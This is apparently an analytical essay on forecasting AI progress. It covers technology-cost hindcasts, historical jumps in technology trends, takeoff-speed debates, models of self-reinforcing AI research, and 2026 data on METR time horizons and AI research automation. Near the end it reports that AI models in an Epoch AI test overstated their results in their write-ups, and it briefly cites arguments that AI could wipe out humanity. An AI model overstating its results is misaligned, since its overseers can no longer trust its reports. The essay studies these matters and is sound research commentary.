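*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared these models with structured surveys of experts on the same six energy technologies. The models' ranges contained the actual 2019 costs much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' median forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the study by CMCC, a climate research centre.

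However, both methods underestimated how fast costs would fall for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason was structural change in the energy sector, caused by policy along with social and market forces. The six technologies shared many of these influences, so the five misses may largely reflect one trend break. The forecasts extended at most ten years ahead, and the researchers warn against concluding that models beat experts in general.

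Experts may do better when asked about a technology's design rather than its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate a design's complexity and need for customisation, and analysts use the ratings to estimate how fast its cost will fall. In a check on three energy technologies, the projected ranges overlapped with 83 to 100 per cent of actual costs.

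Extrapolation had a much clearer advantage over the large energy and climate models. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) examined 2,905 projections of the cost of solar systems from nine modelling teams. On average, the teams projected that costs would fall by 2.6 per cent a year between 2010 and 2020, and no projection was as high as 6 per cent. Costs actually fell by 15 per cent a year. The average projection implied that costs in 2020 would be 77 per cent of their 2010 level, but they were only about 20 per cent. Extrapolating solar power's long-run decline of roughly 10 per cent a year would have given about 35 per cent, which is still too high but much closer.

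The modellers had also used Wright's law, but many had limited how fast solar could spread and set floors on its cost. Actual costs repeatedly fell below those floors. Way and colleagues found no empirical evidence for cost floors and left them out of their own forecasts.

Their method needs an estimate of future production. In the historical tests they used the actual figures, so the tests show how well production predicts cost but not how well anyone can predict production, which is what the flat solar scenarios got wrong. Way and colleagues also observe that the vast majority of technologies have stayed at roughly constant cost after inflation, though steady exponential improvement is common among those that do improve.

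### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked specifically for jumps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). The group defines the size of a jump as the number of years by which progress arrived early. Suppose a measure was rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate. It took five years, so the jump is 95 years.

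AI Impacts studied 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. It found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, but judged only 20 of them to be clear departures from a well-established trend. Of those 20, 14 equaled at least a century of progress. These 14 jumps came from ten events and affected 12 of the 38 trends.

Nuclear weapons produced a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy released per kilogram of explosive. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, produced a jump of 2,085 years in the speed of sending a short message across the ocean, because messages had previously gone by ship. But several famous advances produced no jump of even ten years. Penicillin produced none in American deaths from syphilis, and there were none in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that greatly improved image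 recognition in 2012, also produced none, though AI Impacts could compare it with only two earlier years of competition results.

### How the choice of trends changes the count

AI Impacts gathered around ninety suggestions of possible jumps, many in answer to questions it posted online, and then investigated cases that looked promising (AI Impacts, 2019). This selection was not random and favored trends with jumps, so the group describes its rates as a loose upper bound for similar trends.

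How often jumps appear also depends heavily on what is measured. AI Impacts found jumps of at least ten years in 13 of 16 trends in a single product feature, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. It found them in only two of six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job, and none of those jumps reached a century. One explanation is that a determined builder can push a single feature very far by sacrificing others. Even for a single feature, the size of a jump can depend on how the trend is defined. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structures ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structures standing at the time.

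Analysts can also create or remove a jump by choosing a different curve. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships had 11 jumps between 1637 and 1876 relative to a linear or exponential trend, but none relative to a hyperbolic one, whose growth rate keeps rising. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019), a study of small arms over about 800 years, found no simple trend in the energy of projectiles, but found a smooth, faster-than-exponential trend in a composite measure. The researchers were looking for a measure that changed regularly, so the smooth trend is weak evidence that weapons improved smoothly in every way that mattered.

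Similarly, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* treats the number of events as more informative than the total number of jumps, because one invention can produce jumps in many trends and anyone can define more trends of the same kind.

### Why progress might be smooth

One argument for smooth progress is that many small advances average out. Suppose a technology has 100 independent components that contribute equally to the logarithm of its performance, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a tenfold improvement in any year. In most years, between three and seven components improve, so overall performance grows fairly steadily, by 7 to 17 per cent, even though each component improves only in tenfold jumps.

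There is some evidence that individual specifications of electronic components often improve in steps, even though the industry is famous for steady progress. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used 1.74 million catalogue records to track 29 capabilities, such as memory speed. They looked for years in which the leading products improved by more than about 26 per cent. These years formed 63 episodes, 49 of which lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with such a year, the first year accounted for 79 per cent of the gain on average, though this figure is higher because the windows were chosen to start with a large gain.

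Averaging works less well if one component limits all the others, or if a single discovery improves most of them at once.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that crude versions of a technology tend to come before good ones. He applies this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work that people can. A slightly worse version of AGI should be easier to build, so somebody will probably build it first. That version would transform the economy, so full AGI would arrive in a world that was already changing quickly.

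This view predicts smooth change, but not slow change. Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one year. At 3 per cent growth, output takes about 23 years to double, so even the gradual side of the dispute expects a very large break from the trend.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, replies that the measure that changes steadily may not be the one that matters. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of economic output, which would not usefully measure what AI systems might build for their own purposes after wiping out humanity. Yudkowsky also cites evolution. Human and chimpanzee brains are biologically similar, but only humans developed science and industry, and someone tracking brain size would have had little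 reason to expect this. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for technological ability, whereas AI developers look for useful abilities and so should find and exploit crude versions of them sooner.

The history of explosives supports part of each argument. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in energy per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar, though its evidence on cost was weak. Someone who tracked only cost could have missed a change that transformed war. Christiano's argument is more persuasive when developers can sell or use each crude version than when a system is of little use until it passes a threshold.

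### A base rate for scenario authors

AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 clear jumps of at least a century's progress per trend per year, or about a 1 per cent chance per decade. That average includes long periods of slow technological change. Such jumps occurred in 1.4 per cent of new data points, which would mean about a 13 per cent chance per decade for a measure with one new data point a year. Both rates come from trends already suspected of containing jumps. A scenario author could therefore defend a probability of roughly 1 to 10 per cent per decade for any one measure, and less for a measure chosen at random. Ten independent measures at 5 per cent each would have a 40 per cent chance of at least one jump per decade, which is enough to justify including a jump in some sets.

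These figures are hard to apply to fast trends, which are common in AI. If a quantity doubles every year, ten years of progress is a 1,024-fold increase and a century is about 10³⁰-fold. A sudden fourfold gain would count as only two years of progress, even though it could ruin a plan.

The base rate also gives very little information about trend breaks, because AI Impacts compares each data point with the one before it. If progress became ten times faster and the data were yearly, the first new point would show ten years of progress in one year, a jump of nine years, which is just below the threshold. Later points would start from the new level, and analysts would eventually adopt the new rate as the trend. The group did notice some trend breaks. For example, the doubling time of book production in western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 after the printing press. But it did not estimate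 how often such breaks happen.

Both kinds of test could miss self-reinforcing growth, since it can be smooth and look exponential for years. Nagy and colleagues cite evidence that information technology improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over short ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, assumes that AI capabilities will not jump while computing power and research effort grow gradually. It also considers it plausible that AI systems will accelerate their own improvement by speeding up AI research. Both assumptions can hold, because research effort would grow faster once AI systems supplied it. The hindcasting tests include no comparable case, since people did nearly all the research behind the technologies tested.

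## Why can a fitted trend miss self-reinforcing growth?

If a technology starts to do the research that improves it, its growth can follow an equation that differs only slightly from the one for a steady trend. For a year or two, both equations give almost the same numbers.

### Two equations that start out alike

Let *x* be the quantity an analyst is tracking, scaled so that it equals 1 today, and let d*x*/d*t* be the speed at which it is growing. In exponential growth,

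d*x*/d*t* = *gx*

where *g* is a constant growth rate. Self-reinforcing growth needs one more symbol:

d*x*/d*t* = *gx*^(1+*e*)

Here *e* is a small positive number that sets how strongly growth accelerates. The growth rate is now *gx*^*e*, which rises with *x*.

Suppose the doubling time today is seven months, which makes *g* about 1.19 per year, and *e* is 0.1. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before. The doublings take 6.8 months, then 6.3, then 5.9 and so on. These times form a geometric series, and even an endless series of them adds up to only 101 months. The full solution is

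*x* = 1/(1 − *egt*)^(1/*e*)

and its denominator reaches zero at *t* = 1/(*eg*), about 8.4 years from now. Growth of this kind, which heads for infinity at a finite date, is called hyperbolic.

After one year, the exponential has grown 3.3-fold and the hyperbola 3.5-fold, a gap of about 8 per cent. The hyperbola is 2.3 times higher after three years and 210 times higher after six.

Real data are too noisy to reveal the early gap. In the first year of the example, the doubling time falls from 213 days to 188. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the time horizon of leading systems doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the 95 per cent confidence interval for this estimate as 162 to 223 days, which includes both of the example's doubling times.

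A good fit does not help much either. Suppose an analyst has two years of perfect data from the hyperbola and draws an exponential through the first and last points. The exponential will never be more than about 10 per cent off between those points, which most people would call an excellent fit, but its forecast for year six will be 77 times too low.

Some limit would intervene before the date at which the quantity would become infinite, as in the earlier example of shrinking doubling times. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, stress that acceleration at one time need not last. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that growth can outrun every exponential without becoming infinite at any date. If monthly growth were 10 per cent, then 20, then 30, and kept rising by ten points a month, the quantity would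 still be finite at every future date.

### Where the acceleration would come from

Economists have a standard model of how research produces progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI in this form:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

*A* is the quality of AI software, for example how much useful work it gets out of a given computer. *E* is research effort, which we can think of as the number of researchers. *λ* (lambda) measures how much extra progress comes from adding researchers at the same time, and is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. *β* (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of software quality is *E*^*λ*/*A*^*β*, which rises with research effort and falls as the software improves.

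If the number of researchers stays fixed, progress slows down. If it grows at a steady rate *n*, that growth offsets the slowdown, and software quality eventually grows at the steady rate (*λ*/*β*) × *n*. The ratio *λ*/*β* is called the returns to research effort, *r*. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) explains *r* as the number of times output doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

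A straight trend in AI software partly reflects hiring. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year. Under the model, the trend would have bent downwards if the companies had stopped hiring and nothing else had replaced the missing people.

Now let AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many automated researchers, so *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*. Substituting this into the model gives

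growth rate of *A* = *k*^*λ* × *A*^(*λ*−*β*)

The growth rate rises with *A* if *λ* is larger than *β*, or equivalently if *r* is above 1. The exponent *λ* − *β* is the *e* in the earlier equation. For example, *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.5 give *r* = 1.2 and *e* = 0.1. If *r* is below 1, progress slows even though machines do everything. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would unquestionably cause an "intelligence explosion", but Cunningham and colleagues note that this does not follow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough.

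An analyst cannot determine from the trend in *A* which case applies. If research effort doubles once a year in a field where *r* is 1.2, and 1.5 times a year in a field where *r* is 0.8, software quality doubles 1.2 times a year in both, and the trend lines are identical. After full automation, however, progress accelerates in the first field and fades in the second. I think this is the clearest reason to doubt a fitted trend here, because more data of the same kind would not distinguish the two cases.

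The value of *r* alone does not determine how fast progress would accelerate. Chan and colleagues give an example with *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, in which the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. Progress becomes ten times faster within about 17 months. A *λ* above 1 means researchers help each other more than they duplicate each other's work, whereas Ord and Tadepalli assume *λ* cannot exceed 1. If *λ* is set to 1 and *r* stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

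This kind of loop has a precedent in human history. More people had more ideas about farming, better farming produced more food, and the food supported more people. According to Davidson and colleagues, world population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next three doublings took 660, 140 and 60 years. The loop then weakened as richer families had fewer children. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that models of this kind account fairly well for both the growth of that earlier era and the steady growth rates of recent times. These models predict faster-than-exponential growth again if AI can effectively substitute for human labour, because companies can reinvest output in more AI.

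### How partial automation hides the change

Full automation is unlikely to arrive in one step, and the early steps have surprisingly little effect. Suppose a share *f* of research work, measured by the time it takes people, becomes instantaneous, while the rest takes as long as before. A project that used to take a year now takes 1 − *f* years, so the speed-up is

1/(1 − *f*)

This gives a speed-up of 2 when *f* is 50 per cent, 10 at 90 per cent and 100 at 99 per cent. If the automated share rose by ten percentage points a year from zero, research would take five years to become twice as fast. Its speed would then double between the eighth year and the ninth. An analyst watching the first few years would see a mild improvement that extra hiring could explain.

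Computer scientists call the formula Amdahl's law, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to teams of AI agents. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work *N* times faster than people, the speed-up is 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*N*). With *N* = 10, automating 99 per cent of the work makes research about nine times faster, compared with 100 times if AI did its share instantly.

The formula assumes that extra work on automated tasks cannot make up for the tasks that still need people. Tadepalli allows for some substitution, and with that paper's central value the ceiling rises to about 6 at 50 per cent automation and about 370 at 90 per cent. Research would approach those ceilings only if automated labour were almost unlimited.

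Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, separates how many tasks AI can do from how well it does them. If machines account for 30 per cent of research spending, making them 1 per cent more productive speeds up progress by 0.3 per cent at first. The effect shrinks as the machines improve, because the tasks humans still do limit the pace of research. AI systems could therefore become far better at writing code without speeding up research much, and an observer might reasonably conclude that the feedback was weak. The feedback could become stronger once AI took over the remaining tasks.

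*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* reaches a similar result for the whole economy.

 

In the model of that 2024 paper, growth accelerates towards infinity only after automation passes a threshold, which depends on how far automation has advanced in both research and ordinary production. Data from below the threshold would give little warning of this. Tadepalli finds that progress can accelerate even while people still do some of the work, provided that their share shrinks fast enough and AI systems become efficient enough for a fixed stock of computers to supply the growing amount of automated labour.

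### Past trends already contain feedback

Defenders of extrapolation can answer that feedback loops are not new. Engineers have long used computers to design better chips, and Chan and colleagues accept that past technologies involved such loops. Cunningham and colleagues go further, saying that most technologies arguably have feedback effects and that AI has long had them. Yet many of these technologies improved at a roughly steady exponential rate for decades.

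In the research model, suppose a 1 per cent improvement in AI raises total research effort by *s* per cent, and a 1 per cent increase in the human workforce raises it by 1 − *s* per cent. Progress becomes self-sustaining only if *r* × *s* is above 1. With *r* = 1.2, *s* has to exceed about 0.83. Below that level, feedback makes the trend steeper but leaves it straight. For each 1 per cent of growth in the human workforce, software quality would grow 1.2 per cent without feedback, 1.26 per cent with *s* = 0.2, and 1.5 per cent with *s* = 0.5.

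An analyst who extrapolates such a trend has already included the feedback, perhaps unknowingly. Adding a further speed-up because "AI now helps with AI research" would count the same effect twice. This is a good objection to any scenario that projects acceleration merely because a feedback loop exists.

However, it works only while *s* stays constant. At *s* = 0.8 the figure rises to 6 per cent, and at slightly higher values of *s* there is no steady trend. Chip-design software never came close to replacing chip designers, so the history of computing provides little evidence about values this high. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI's weight in research is rising and how far it can rise.

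### What could cap the loop

Even a feedback loop that starts to accelerate can stop early. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves only some of the algorithms that matter. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power needed to train a system. Even if AI cut one process's share to almost nothing, training would become at most twice as efficient. The data would look self-reinforcing for a while, then flatten.

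Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and automated researchers might have to wait for it. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that computing power will probably keep growing, so a model that holds it fixed is conservative in that respect. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add a financial feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough, but the argument depends heavily on that condition.

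The time each round of improvement takes may be the hardest limit to overcome. Ord proves that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the time per round shrinks towards zero. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more. If each round doubled a system's ability and no round could take less than three months, growth would settle at 16-fold a year. That would be a trend break rather than an explosion, though still much faster than the 3.3-fold a year in the opening example.

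### A parameter that fits almost any future

An exponential can miss acceleration, so an analyst might instead fit the hyperbolic equation and estimate *e* from the data. The table shows how the opening example changes with *e*, keeping the initial doubling time at seven months.

| *e* | Growth after 1 year | After 3 years | After 6 years | Reaches infinity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 3.1-fold | 21-fold | 220-fold | never |
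| 0 | 3.3-fold | 35-fold | 1,250-fold | never |
| 0.05 | 3.4-fold | 51-fold | 6,700-fold | 16.8 years |
| 0.1 | 3.5-fold | 82-fold | 263,000-fold | 8.4 years |
| 0.2 | 3.9-fold | 510-fold | past the limit | 4.2 years |

The first four rows differ by only about 15 per cent after one year, so an analyst with a short, noisy record could defend any of them. The analyst could therefore make almost any forecast while appearing to follow the data. Published estimates of *r* do not yet settle which row is right, because their ranges generally include values both above and below 1.

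A curve that allows for feedback can forecast far worse than a plain exponential, as the population record shows. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to about two thousand years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The fit was good, but the growth rate peaked later that decade, and the date has now passed with a little over 8 billion people alive. An exponential that continued the growth of the 1950s, at nearly 2 per cent a year, would have given about 10 billion, which is too high but much closer.

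The shape of a trend also depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord observes that progress in computer chess looks linear in Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength, but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, because Elo is a logarithm of those odds. A system's time horizon could in principle go to infinity simply because the system had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if it still lacked other abilities, so a hyperbola in that measure would not by itself show that an intelligence explosion was under way.

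### What a trend line is still good for

For short plans, the trend is still hard to improve on. In the opening example, ignoring the feedback produces an error of 8 per cent over a year, which is small compared with the ordinary errors in the hindcasting tests. The trend also gives an analyst one of the two growth rates needed to estimate *r*, which equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues caution that this method relies on steady growth, so it may fail once the feedback strengthens.

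Analysts can also use the fitted line to look for self-reinforcing growth, by refitting it to successive periods and checking whether the doubling time is falling. With *e* = 0.1, the doubling time falls by about 0.8 months each year, from 7 months to 4.5 after three years, and careful measurement has a reasonable chance of detecting that change. A temporary growth spurt could also shorten the doubling time, so analysts would need separate evidence of how much of the research AI was doing. If the loop were real and nothing capped it, the formula would break down a little over five years after the end of those three years.

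## Has AI progress sped up, and is AI's part in AI research the cause?

In March 2025 METR estimated that the time horizon of leading AI systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 3.6 months. Progress on METR's tasks has clearly sped up, but most of the change dates from 2024, when AI systems still did little AI research. The evidence that AI's contribution to research is now speeding up progress further is more recent, and much of it comes from inside one company.

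### From seven months to 3.6

METR mainly uses software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a computer can score. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human times come from skilled professionals who start each task with little background on it. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire could finish in two hours, and someone who knew the project might need much less time.

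METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and retested 14 models. The table gives doubling times in days, with 95 per cent confidence intervals where METR reported them.

| Models included | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 (old results used for models before 2023) |
| From 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
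| From 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Both task sets show faster growth in later years, but changing the tasks alone cut the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The new tasks lowered the scores of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, which made the measured growth between them faster.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, gives the latest estimate of the doubling time: 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This is slightly longer than the 89 days METR estimated in January for models since 2024, but the tasks changed again in between, so the difference does not show a slowdown. The estimates also give no sign that the doubling time kept shrinking after 2024, as it would in self-reinforcing growth.

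Public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best model in March 2025 had a horizon of about one hour. Extending the seven-month trend from there would have given about seven hours by November 2026, roughly a quarter of the actual figure, while the 3.6-month trend would have given 47 hours. The rise from one hour to 27 in 20 months is a doubling every 4.2 months, though the two figures come from different task sets.

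### Why the horizon is hard to measure

METR considers measurements above 16 hours on its January task set unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the other 26. The results are therefore imprecise. For example, Claude Opus 4.5, a model the AI company Anthropic released in late 2025, had an estimated horizon of a little over five hours, with a confidence interval from about three hours to twelve.

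Even the hardest tasks soon became too easy for newer models. In June METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of them and could not set an upper limit on its ability. The results fit a model roughly on trend, but they could not have ruled out one well above it.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. If such an error is constant, it shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope, but an error that grows with task length would change the slope. This could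 happen if the people timed on the harder tasks were also more skilled, but METR's public data do not allow a test of this.

METR's method treats every tenfold increase in task length as equally hard for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour in early 2025. Leading models moved through this easier range between those dates, when the measured trend began to steepen, so part of the apparent speed-up may be an artifact of METR's scale. The later climb from one hour to 27 hours took place where Fithian's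 curve is close to METR's assumption, although his data came from the older tasks.

METR's tasks also provide little evidence about work that is hard to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

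### Statistical tests for a trend break

The research group Epoch AI publishes a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests on a single scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for a change of pace in four measures: this index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

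Epoch AI used hindcasting to compare eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola. Starting from the early data, it checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process.

For three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, work through a problem at length before they answer. They started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, so the change was both a jump and a trend break. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up, but Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a break reliably.

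Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact growth rate. In March 2025, METR had preferred an exponential to a hyperbola because the exponential fitted much better, but that comparison included only a few months of reasoning models.

The two-line result supports extrapolation less than it might seem to, because nobody could have fitted the second line before reasoning models existed. A forecaster in early 2024 would have had to extend the first line or guess that a new kind of training was about to change the slope.

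Epoch AI reported on 11 November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index, five points above GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in the autumn. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point gain would normally take about four months. This one came sooner, but one record is not enough to establish a new trend.

### What caused the break of 2024?

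Reasoning training is the most likely cause. Developers give a model problems with checkable answers, let it make many attempts, and reinforce the ones that succeed. This works best in programming and mathematics, which is where Epoch AI found the speed-up. However, in the same few months, companies also began using more computing power to answer each question, and Epoch AI cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

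If reasoning training is the cause, the faster trend may not last. A company that spends 1 per cent of its training budget on reasoning training can increase that spending tenfold at little cost. Once the share reaches 50 per cent, the company can only double it before having to increase the whole budget. Progress could then return to a slower rate without any change in how research is done.

Investment explains less of the break. Spending on computers and staff was already growing quickly before 2024, and only faster growth would have made the trend steeper. But some of the gains from reasoning training depend on investment, since companies could not have run so many practice attempts on the computers they had a few years earlier.

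AI's help with research came too late to explain the break, but it could have caused a second speed-up in 2026. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems wrote only a few per cent of its approved code in January 2025, after the first reasoning models had appeared, and over 80 per cent by May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

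### A second speed-up inside Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR interview its staff and examine internal data on its research, including results for unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that AI systems doing AI research probably accounted for most of the increase.

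If the pace doubled and AI's help caused more than half of the increase, then that help alone made progress at least 1.5 times as fast. Under the simple formula for partial automation, 1/(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of research work automated, a 1.5-fold speed-up requires automating a third of the work. Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent would give a speed-up of about 1.35 times. People also work faster on tasks they share with AI systems, so METR's estimate is plausible, though towards the high end of what the published automation figures suggest.

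Outsiders cannot check most of the case for AI R&D acceleration at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published argument relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, applied to public and internal models.

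In that data, a single large step could look like a faster trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that it fitted a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR argues against a jump with no change in slope, but a jump combined with a steeper slope would leave less for AI's research contribution to explain. Jumps from building larger models could continue only if the company kept making models larger at the same rate. Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one step and no change in the trend, since the faster slope becomes visible only when internal models are included.

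The finding surprised people who know the field well. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes confirmation bias a less likely explanation for the finding.

Randomised experiments measure AI's help more directly. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours trying to make an AI training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, from June. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The newer model's benefit over working without AI should be larger, since the experiment compared two models. But this was a small pilot with a single task whose result was easy to check. A team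 that has to choose what to study and wait for experiments will gain less.

### What research agents can and cannot do

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Its *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports on tasks that its own researchers gave to agents. In October the agents completed, without further help, an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that results were uneven, with agents succeeding 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but failing 75 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users up to $23,000.

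The rise from 23 to 46 per cent is hard to interpret because researchers decide which tasks to hand over. It overstates the agents' improvement if researchers learned to choose tasks that agents could manage, and understates it if, as agents improved, researchers gave them harder tasks of the same length. OpenAI also cautioned, in an earlier report of the same name from September, that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress will probably not keep up with measures of code written or experiments run.

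In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses these figures to argue that METR's measure greatly exaggerates what AI can do at work. At an 80 per cent success rate, horizons estimated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data for the same models, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam's figures imply that the horizon in OpenAI's data was only about 12 minutes. He also found that it grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend.

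Part of this gap comes from requiring an 80 per cent success rate. In real work, some tasks are impossible as described or depend on information that the agent does not have. If 15 per cent of tasks at every length are like this, an agent has to complete 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. If more than 20 per cent are, the agent has no 80 per cent horizon, however capable it is. The agents that had a 12-minute horizon by Naam's estimate completed almost half of the tasks lasting two to four hours, which looks much closer to METR's results. Still, Naam is right that work inside a company is messier than METR's tasks, and METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole.

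For self-reinforcing growth, it matters more whether AI systems can find better ways to train AI systems. Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and funded thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

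The comparison is somewhat biased against the models, since Epoch AI chose a human method because it had worked. Many researchers who tried to improve training in the same period presumably found nothing as good, and a typical researcher with the same budget might also have scored poorly. But one success can benefit every later model, so the best results matter more than typical ones, and the models did not come close to matching the human method.

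Kirgis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 after giving agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article about the work, calls the findings tentative and promises larger samples and newer models. The team is known for being sceptical of explosive AI progress, but some of the collaborators it recruited did not share that view.

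These results are consistent with a real but limited speed-up, in which agents can take over much of the coding and monitoring while people still choose the questions and have most of the new ideas. In September, METR observed that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step forward on checkable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research (METR, 2026).

### Returns to research and the supply of computers

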